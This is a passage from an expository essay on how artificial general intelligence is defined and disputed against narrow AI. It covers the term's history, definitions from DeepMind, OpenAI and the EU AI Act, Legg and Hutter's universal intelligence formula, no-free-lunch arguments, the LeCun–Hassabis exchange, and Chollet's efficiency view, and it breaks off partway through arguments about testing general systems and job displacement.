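# Artificial general intelligence and narrow tools: the distinction and the dispute over it

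## The term AGI, its origin and its competing definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can competently do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. Its opposite is narrow AI, which engineers build or train for one task or a few. Researchers have never agreed on one definition of AGI. They also disagree about whether it already exists, how soon it might, and whether the term refers to anything.

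Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, as distinct from how well it does each one. The chess engine Stockfish plays better than any human but does nothing else; it cannot summarise a letter or discuss a game it has played. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. The same model can draft a letter, translate it, look for a bug in a program and attempt a game of chess.

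LLMs complicate this contrast because they also start from a single task, predicting the next word. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers this task special. In his view, predicting text well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and a model that has mastered it can handle an open-ended range of requests. If he is right, the number of tasks a system is trained on is a poor guide to how narrow it will be.

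### Where the term came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that self-replicating molecular factories could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to stabilise, and named AI as another source of the same danger. He used the term for systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to copy the brain's design or be conscious. He cared about whether a machine could run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle in place of people, who get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight.

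The researchers who made the term popular had not read him. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better.

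Sources differ slightly on the dates. Goertzel places the exchange in "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, places it in 2001. Goertzel remembers the book as published in 2005, but the publisher's record for Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), *Artificial General Intelligence*, lists the hardcover as published in November 2006 and the copyright as 2007. By any of these dates, Gubrud used the term several years earlier.

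Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, already called the idea "strong AI". Goertzel and Pennachin objected to the term for two reasons. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of existing systems such as IBM's Deep Blue, which played chess well. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the claim, discussed by John Searle, that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, avoided the insult by contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI". The two editors disliked this pairing but kept the term "narrow AI". *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, their opening chapter of the book, applies it to the vast bulk of the field and lists chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving as its specialities.

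That sentence was as much a complaint as a description. *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, a 2024 Scientific American article, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute as saying that the term appealed to people who saw their field narrowing in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, and it seemed to them that too many colleagues were content to master one game at a time. In his preface to the book, Goertzel (2007) borrowed a line from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, about "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Goertzel told Musser that anyone who spoke of building real thinking machines in those years was considered "a nutcase".

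Joanna Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, was also working in AI at the time and remembers the word differently. She saw it as "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those doing serious work and those wasting their time on small problems, although some of those problems, including games, later helped advance the whole field. The preface partly supports her account, since it distinguishes AGI work from "run-of-the-mill" research. The term was therefore first used to promote one research programme over another, years before any company had a product to sell under that name.

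Goertzel has never thought the name a good fit. "Artificial" suggests a tool, and he had more than tools in mind. "Intelligence" has no agreed meaning. "General" is wrong if taken literally, because every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others. He kept "general" on the understanding that generality comes in degrees, and he proposed a formal definition that separates generality from the degree of intelligence.

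### Breadth, performance and autonomy

People who argue about AGI often conflate three properties that can vary separately: how many kinds of task a system can handle, how well it performs them, and how much it does without a person directing it.

People most often confuse breadth with performance. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. But a system can have one without the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first LLMs attempted almost any task involving words, although they could barely put a paragraph together.

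Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this observation into a grid in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They reviewed nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test onwards, and concluded that a usable one should describe what a system can do, not how it does it. The grid's columns separate narrow systems from general ones, and its rows are levels of performance. From level 2 upwards, they compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

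| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Ordinary software or human work | Calculator, compiler | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
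| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human being | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues rated early ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" because a system's rating depends on its minimum performance over most tasks. They judged that the chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but that their mathematics and factual accuracy kept the overall rating down. A calculator is at level 0, even though it beats everyone at arithmetic, because they do not count it as AI. Level 0 therefore depends on whether something counts as AI, unlike the other levels, which depend on how well a system performs.

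The grid also does not fully specify how to measure generality. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks that make it up, and they decline to fix the share a system must pass, saying only that it will probably be very high and less than 100%. A benchmark is normally a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but they want a "living" one to which testers keep adding. Testers can easily refute a claim of generality by finding things people can typically do and the system cannot, but to confirm one they must judge when the remaining failures are too odd to matter, so two careful people could place the same model a row apart on the grid.

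Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from no AI through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert to AI as an agent. In the wider debate, a tool is a system that acts only within a task its user sets and has no goals of its own, and an agent is one that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Morris and colleagues hold that greater capability makes more autonomy possible but does not guarantee it, because designers and users still decide how much to allow. Someone could build an AGI and allow it little autonomy, whereas a fully self-driving car would be a narrow system that operates without a human driver. "Narrow" and "tool" therefore mean different things, though writers who contrast "AGI" with "narrow tools" tend to treat them as synonyms.

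### What each definition counts

OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes autonomy part of the definition, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, instead defined it in an early 2026 interview with Big Technology as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". These definitions compare with the two older ones and the DeepMind grid as follows.

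| Whose definition | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | The brain's complexity and speed; general knowledge; usefulness across industry and war | Consciousness; any skill the job does not need |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Some self-understanding and self-control; solving varied problems and learning to solve unforeseen ones | Any comparison with people |
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | High autonomy; beating people at most paid work | Abilities with no clear economic value |
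| Morris and colleagues, 2023, "Competent AGI" | Matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Physical skill; consciousness; autonomy; actual use |
| Hassabis to Big Technology, 2026 | Every cognitive capability people have | Economic output; credit for partial coverage |

Definitions of AGI that compare systems with people differ in which people they use. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare a system with people who already have the relevant skill. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. Testers would give people and the system the same tasks under the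 same conditions, then find where the system falls in the human distribution for each faculty. A system above the human median on all ten would match at least half of the sample. Hassabis, the company's CEO, sets a higher bar than either paper. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, his examples of what is still missing are an Einstein, a Picasso and a Mozart. The gap between the median adult in Burnell's sample and Einstein is large enough to account for a good deal of disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

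Definitions of AGI have mostly stopped including physical work. In 1970 Minsky expected a machine that would read Shakespeare and also "grease a car", and a later proposal, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that an AGI should be able to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Machines still struggled with doorknobs and laundry. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions then lost their connection with the physical world, and AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The change is defensible, but it also made AGI easier to achieve. Morris and colleagues still count physical ability as adding to a system's generality. OpenAI's phrase is ambiguous on this point because much economically valuable work is manual, but Morris and colleagues read the company's decision to close its robotics division in 2021 as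 a sign that it did not mean to include such work.

Another difficulty with defining AGI by economic value is that a system earns nothing while it stays in the laboratory. Morris and colleagues therefore propose defining AGI by what a system could do, so that a legal ban or public distaste would not affect whether it qualifies. Deciding whether a system qualifies then depends on tests, which have their own problems.

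The wording has also changed within single organisations. *The OpenAI Mission*, a post by OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" where the Charter uses "highly autonomous systems", a difference that matters to anyone who fears agents more than tools. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers only to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term. Burnell and colleagues quote Gubrud's original definition without the words "industrial or military". Other definitions in use include formal ones by Legg and Marcus Hutter and by François Chollet, a test-based one by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and one in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

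The definitions of AGI vary so much that people can reach opposite conclusions about the same machines without being wrong about the machines themselves. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, based on models that Morris and colleagues placed at the lowest level that counts as AI. Musser reports that when OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Goertzel tried Astra and found it quicker than himself but lacking a creative spark.

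### General-purpose AI in European law

Legislators in the European Union needed a category that a court could apply, and they avoided the word AGI. Their AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models". The European Commission explains that such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of products. The Act's *Recital 97* gives legal certainty as the reason for defining these models clearly and separately from the AI systems that companies build with them.

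The EU AI Act sets no human benchmark for "competently", whereas "competent" in the DeepMind grid means level with the median skilled adult. A mediocre chatbot can therefore qualify under the Act, while a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist presumably would not, because it does only one thing.

Since "significant generality" is hard to measure, regulators use the amount of computation in training as a first sign of it. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* in July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a summary from a digital-policy project, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single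 steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Above 10²⁵, a hundred times as much, a model may count as posing "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack, in addition to providing the documentation required of every general-purpose provider.

The amount of computation used to train a model does not directly measure the breadth of its abilities, and the guidelines allow for this. The law firm Freshfields notes that the threshold is only indicative: a model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images stays outside the category however much computation it took, and a model below the threshold can be included if it is general enough. The Commission also treats the ability to generate language as a strong sign of general purpose, which is close to Agüera y Arcas's view of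 language but does not imply his conclusion that AGI is here. The draft had put the threshold at 10²², a tenth of the final figure, so some models changed category between the two texts with no change in what they could do. Such a shift would be a problem for a theory of intelligence, but it is ordinary for a rule about who has to file paperwork, which is all the Act claims to provide.

### What a sceptic may doubt

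"Sceptic" is ambiguous in this dispute because it can refer to three separate doubts, and people who share one may reject the others.

Some researchers doubt that the term names anything. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. In her view, different problems call for different abilities, which can interfere with each other: young children learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons they are poor at long-term planning. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, disputes the "g factor", the single quantity that many psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel had considered the term's association with g one of its strengths. No benchmark score would persuade someone with this doubt, because they object to adding up the scores at all.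 Their objection does not imply that AI is weak or harmless.

A different doubt, that AGI is near, usually comes from people who think the term is meaningful. When Big Technology asked Hassabis about Sam Altman's view that the term is under-defined and that AGI has already "whooshed by", he rejected it and said that AGI should not become a marketing term. His own estimate, according to heise online, is five to ten years. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Unlike Gopnik's claim, a claim about timing can be overturned by a new model within months. It also depends on the definition of AGI, since a date for matching the median adult is a poor guide to a date for matching Einstein.

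Finally, someone may grant that AGI is a real threshold and a close one, but doubt that crossing it would change much. Morris and colleagues give one reason for this doubt when they observe that a system able to do valuable work may never do it, for legal, ethical or social reasons. This shows that a system can have less effect than its abilities would allow, but not by how much or for how long. Morris and colleagues don't share the doubt themselves, and think that Competent AGI may bring rapid social change. Goertzel's remark to Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point" offers another reason, although he draws the opposite conclusion and expects machines to go straight past it.

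## Theoretical arguments over whether general intelligence is one property

If general intelligence is a single property, someone should be able to define it and rank systems by how much of it they have. The best-known attempt is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The paper condenses definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence, which it then turns into a formula: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

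### The formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter use "agent" for anything that receives signals and responds with actions. Deep Blue is an agent in this sense, and so is a person pressing buttons, whether or not either pursues a goal of its own. The environment is whatever the agent deals with, such as a game or a maze. On each turn the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses its next action. Rewards take the place of instructions because many agents understand no language; people train dogs in much the same way. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is

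Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent and μ is one environment. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string will reproduce them.
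- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

Some environments have to count for more than others because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the sequence and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that rewards agents, on average, for choosing the simpler explanation.

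Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess, a fairly complex environment, has a small weight, and the machine collects little reward anywhere else. A crude program that only tallies which action has led to reward after each observation would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

An example with three environments illustrates the sum. A specialist earns all the available reward in one environment and none in the other two, while a generalist earns half the available reward in each.

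| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Complexity and weight on machine A | Complexity and weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 4 bits, 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 3 bits, 0.125 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 bits, 0.0625 | 2 bits, 0.25 |

On machine A, the specialist scores 0.25 and the generalist scores half of 0.4375, or about 0.22. The specialist scores higher despite failing two of the three environments, because the one it has mastered is the simplest. Υ adds up weighted performance, so it does not measure breadth on its own. A middling total can come from mediocre performance in many environments or excellent performance in a few simple ones. The score guarantees breadth only near the top of the scale, since an agent can't get there without doing well in most simple environments and fairly well in many complex ones.

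### Why the score depends on the reference machine

Machine B reverses the complexities. The same two agents collect the same rewards as before, but the specialist's score falls to about 0.06 while the generalist's stays at 0.22. A reference machine is in effect a programming language, and every language can express some things more briefly than others. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments.

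Legg and Hutter thought the choice of machine mattered little for complexity. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator. That length is a fixed number of bits, which they expected to be small for reasonable machines. In the formula for Υ, however, complexity appears in an exponent. Two extra bits cut the specialist's score by three quarters, and ten would divide it by about a thousand.

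Hutter later helped show how serious the problem is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). His ideal learner, AIXI, has the highest possible Υ when it and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter described an environment that gives no reward ever again if an agent starts with AIXI's first action, and full reward if it starts with any other. If the measure gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that a reference machine can be chosen so that the policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, and in the abstract they call the measure "entirely subjective".

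Bad starting assumptions do much less harm in prediction than in action. A program that predicts the next digit of a sequence receives the correct digit after each guess, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. An agent observes only the consequences of the actions it takes. If its starting assumptions assign a high probability of disaster to every departure from a routine, it will stick to the routine and never collect the evidence that would correct them.

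Leike and Hutter admit that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but by their own bounds these machines are not far from ordinary ones. About seven extra bits are enough to run ordinary programs on a machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed policy as long as that policy's expected reward is more than 1% of the maximum. Nobody has found a principled way to exclude such machines. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but no stable set of weights exists. Another option is to require a short translator to some accepted reference machine, but people would still have to agree on the reference machine.

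Some critics also reject the reason for favouring simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to Occam's razor as a foundation for the measure, but not to relating intelligence to decisions across many environments. Without Occam's razor, the sum over environments still needs weights, and there is no agreed way to choose them.

Even after a reference machine has been chosen, nobody can calculate Υ. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces some output requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore treats a practical test as an approximation. Such a test can only evaluate an agent in a finite sample of environments.

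Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence cannot be computed, which they defended by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, which no finite set of checks can establish. If they instead defined it as one that passes a particular set of checks, someone could write a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if intelligence were defined by a fixed list of tasks, someone could build an unintelligent system that completed them all. This is a fair defence of using an uncomputable definition, but the score would still depend on the reference machine even if someone could calculate it exactly.

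### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to show that no learner can be general. Suppose a hidden rule labels each of four objects "yes" or "no", which makes 16 possible rules. Once a learner has seen the labels of three objects, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the fourth. If all 16 rules are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time, including always betting against the pattern so far.

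*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) contains a general no-free-lunch theorem for learning from examples. If every possible labelling is equally likely, any algorithm's expected error on unseen cases is the same as that of random guessing, (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of labels. The mathematician David Wolpert had proved a broader form of the theorem, and he and William Macready published results for optimisation in 1997. According to the 2011 paper, people often cite such theorems to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that researchers should concentrate on particular domains.

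Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, use the theorem in this way in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They conclude that a system able to learn or do anything computable is not feasible. They also argue that a learner that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none left for each. This second argument doesn't depend on the theorem, but it does require infinitely many tasks. Dividing the same energy among the several thousand things people do for a living leaves a small amount for each, which may be enough.

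The usual reply is that real-world problems are not drawn uniformly. Under a uniform draw, the digit after a long run of 1s is as likely to be 0 as 1, but almost everyone would expect another 1. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in 500 can be compressed by even ten bits. A uniformly drawn problem is therefore almost always noise, and failing to learn noise is not a defect in a learner. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that neural networks have a built-in bias towards such problems.

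This reply seems right to me about the theorem, since an AGI doesn't need to predict coin tosses. But it rests on an assumption about the world that no theorem proves. It also leaves open whether one system can match a separate specialist on every task, because a system could be able to learn every problem in a structured set and still learn most of them rather badly.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

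The same disagreement became public on 15 December 2025, when the podcast The Information Bottleneck released *EP20* (2025), an episode with LeCun, who was then leaving Meta. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that the concept "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. He called people's belief that they are general "simply an illusion". His example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because we lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had more mildly called AGI "kind of a misnomer".

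Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that, under the no free lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it meets, but his claim was about what a brain could learn in principle. He described brains and AI foundation models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and said they were "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

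Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors replied in their 2026 paper that they had not confused the two ideas, since they deny that people have either kind of intelligence. They argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They add that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

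Neither side's favourite argument quite supports its conclusion. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, yet it learns nothing until someone writes a program that learns. Being able to run any computation is therefore much weaker than being able to learn any skill, and Hassabis addresses that difference only with the phrase "given enough time". Chess is mainly evidence about performance. Carlsen loses to Stockfish, but he can also cook, argue and learn Portuguese, and most definitions of AGI require that kind of breadth. Echolocation, another of the paper's examples, is better evidence for LeCun because other animals can do it and people mostly can't.

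In 2007, Legg and Hutter had already accepted LeCun's premise that human intelligence is specialised. They wrote that much of the human brain processes information from the senses and is "thus quite specialised", and wondered whether people would score especially high on Υ, their measure of universal intelligence. Legg nevertheless expects a "minimal AGI", possibly as early as 2028. The view that people are specialists among all possible minds is consistent with the view that matching them would be a landmark.

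The dispute may be partly about words. LeCun expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", which *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a LessWrong post, treats as a prediction of AGI under another name. He and his co-authors propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as an alternative. It would be able to adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and to useful tasks beyond the human range, which is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. LeCun and Hassabis also largely agreed about existing machines in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), both said at Davos that month that LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" it.

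LeCun's co-authors say that the wording matters because it sets the goal of a whole field, and people who think humans are general will aim to imitate them. They also call it circular to define generality by human abilities and then treat humanity as the model of it. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego take a different view of definition by example. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their 2026 comment in Nature as arguing that we can recognise clear cases without exact boundaries, such as that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator lacks it. That answers the charge of circularity, since people learn many ordinary words from examples, but it helps less with disputed cases. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, the four scholars conclude that current LLMs already count as AGI, a claim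 that LeCun and Hassabis both denied.

### Efficiency instead of skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skill. This efficiency is measured over a stated range of tasks, allowing for how much each task differs from anything the system has met before. He treats skilled performance as a product of intelligence rather than as intelligence itself. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this roughly as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

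Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. Chollet's definition of intelligence ranks the first far higher, unless its programmers supplied the strategy in advance. The definition corrects for both experience and built-in knowledge because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough data or enough hand-written rules, as Deep Blue's developers did with rules, and the resulting system may be useless when the task changes.

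Chollet measures intelligence relative to a scope of tasks, so his measure is not universal. He says that general AI should be benchmarked against human intelligence, with similar starting knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues call his definition the closest to their own but reject the human benchmark and object to the word "general", which Chollet applies to people only "in a limited sense". LeCun's later remarks are closer still. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that he cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

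Chollet's definition also has problems. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. The definition leaves out, for example, the intelligence of a retired surgeon who learns slowly but knows a great deal. Applying the definition also requires particular tasks. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are easy for people and hard to memorise, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may measure an aptitude for that class of puzzle. His formal version draws on the same branch of mathematics as Υ, so its quantities cannot be computed exactly either.

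Efficiency also doesn't settle whether general intelligence is one property. The 2022 paper argues that a more intelligent system, in Chollet's sense, must also be more general, because it can acquire a wider range of skills. That follows only if efficiency at one kind of task carries over to others. A single efficiency score for a range of tasks could again describe either a generalist that learns all of them at a moderate rate or a specialist that learns half of them very efficiently and the rest hardly at all.

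### Whether language is enough

Agüera y Arcas's view that predicting text is a special task gives a reason to expect abilities to develop together, at least in LLMs. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase echoes a term from computer science, where a problem is "complete" for a class if a solution to it would yield a solution to every other problem in the class. Predicting how a text continues can require arithmetic when the text is a sum, or some understanding of motives when it is a novel.

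Brain damage can take away a person's ability to speak or understand words but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas accepts this but argues that LLMs, unlike people, have no clean separation between language and reasoning. They can also call on other computational modules where they are weak. If so, human psychology is a poor guide to whether a machine with one of these abilities will have the others.

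In computer science, a claim that language is complete needs a proof that every other problem reduces to it, and nobody has offered one. Agüera y Arcas observes that LLMs turned out to do things they weren't directly trained to do, which is evidence of breadth but doesn't show where that breadth ends. LeCun puts the limit well short of the physical world. He points out that machines mastered calculus decades ago and still can't do what any cat can, and he doesn't think that turning the world into word-like units will change that. Calls to other modules are also ambiguous evidence, since a system that hands its chess to a chess engine has not acquired chess through language.

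Joscha Bach objects that LLMs have to read the whole internet and that they use too much computing power for even the simplest query. He would expect a truly intelligent system to be "much more compact than us". His objections concern the resources a system uses, which are the denominator in Chollet's terms, while Agüera y Arcas counts the skills it acquires. Both could be right about the same model. Bach's objection would matter a great deal for learning a subject with little written about it, because a system that needs millions of examples will then fail on breadth too.

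### General and universal

Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence resolves many of these arguments. The no-free-lunch theorems, the division of energy among infinitely many tasks, and the tiny fraction of possible functions that a brain can handle all count against universal intelligence. They don't rule out a system that can do what people do, because people already do it with finite brains.

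Scoring systems only on human tasks avoids the infinite sum and the uncomputable complexities, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give plumbing relative to accountancy, much as Υ requires a choice of reference machine. Different weights can again reverse the ranking of the specialist and the generalist. This is an argument against any single ranking of intelligence, and it applies to the adding up of scores that Gopnik criticizes as much as to Υ. It doesn't count against breadth, because one can describe breadth task by task.

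The arguments that do count against general intelligence in the ordinary sense concern interference between abilities. Gopnik made one about children. Goldfeder and colleagues add that training a network on several tasks can harm its performance when the tasks compete for the same capacity, an effect called negative transfer. They also argue that a generalist organism never has the ideal traits for any one habitat. These points apply whether the list of tasks is short or infinite. Their strength depends on how much the tasks share and how much capacity is available, which theory does not determine. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with common structure can help one another, and that a broad system might match a protein-folding specialist if it routed the work to a specialised part of itself. In a Daedalus interview, LeCun (2026) calls today's successful protein models "really specialized"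 but mentions a hope for more generic ones.

A collection of specialised parts behind one interface could meet most definitions of AGI, including the one by Morris and colleagues, without having a single property of general intelligence. Whether a system has such a property matters most for predicting what it will be able to do. Anyone who expects a model's gains in mathematics to bring gains in management or medicine assumes that these abilities have a common source, and showing that the model can already do many different things is not enough to establish that.

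## Theoretical arguments that a general system would differ in kind from a tool

A sceptic might call an AGI made of specialised parts a well-stocked toolbox, but believers think it would differ in kind from a tool. Some argue that nobody could test such a system the way engineers test a tool, or that it would take over new kinds of work as well as existing ones. Others expect useful tools to become agents, or expect a system that can do AI research to build better successors. These arguments don't require general intelligence to be a single property, so they are compatible with much of what LeCun says about specialisation.

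### Testing without a list of uses

Engineers usually establish that a tool works by trying it on the job it is for. The argument that this method fails for a general system runs as follows:

1. Testing gives assurance about a tool because its makers know what people will use it for and roughly how it can fail.
2. Nobody can list in advance everything people will ask of a general system, or all the ways it could fail.
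3. Testing therefore cannot give the same assurance about a general system.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, treats translation as a typical bounded task, one that ends when the text has been translated. He argues that stable products with a specific purpose are well suited to extensive testing before release. A tester can collect contracts, novels and medical leaflets and compare the program's translations with those of good translators. No such collection exists for an assistant that also writes software and gives legal advice, because users will think of tasks that the testers did not.

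The best objection is that companies can test the product instead of the model. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, separates invention, which produces methods and capabilities such as LLMs, from innovation, which turns them into products such as a code editor. He argues that testing a model doesn't show whether the products are useful. The makers of a code editor can test it on code, whatever else the model inside could do. Drexler adds that broad knowledge need not mean a broad range of actions. A translation system that knew psychology, geophysics and chemistry would translate better without being able to do anything else.

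This works as long as the seller keeps the product narrow. Many customers pay for an assistant because it is open-ended, so a company that sells one has not narrowed the product. Even a code editor built on a general model keeps the model's other abilities, so its testers have to check that users can't easily reach them.

Sceptics accept a good deal of the argument's second premise. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call it a "category error" to use laboratory tests to judge whether a system outperforms people at their jobs, because the answer also depends on how people organise work around the system. They add that no simulation would reproduce the messiness of the real world convincingly enough. They infer that businesses will have to adopt AI slowly and carefully, but a believer in the argument could infer from the same premise that businesses will release systems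 nobody understands. Which inference is right depends on whether businesses wait for evidence before they deploy, and the limits of testing don't settle that.

### Who would do the new work

Spreadsheets took over much of the arithmetic that clerks used to do, and many clerks moved on to work that spreadsheets could not do. Believers doubt that people could keep moving on in this way:

1. When a narrow tool automates a task, people can move to tasks the tool cannot do, including new ones.
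2. A general system could learn the new tasks too, and do them as well as people and more cheaply.
3. People could therefore no longer count on new work to replace the old.

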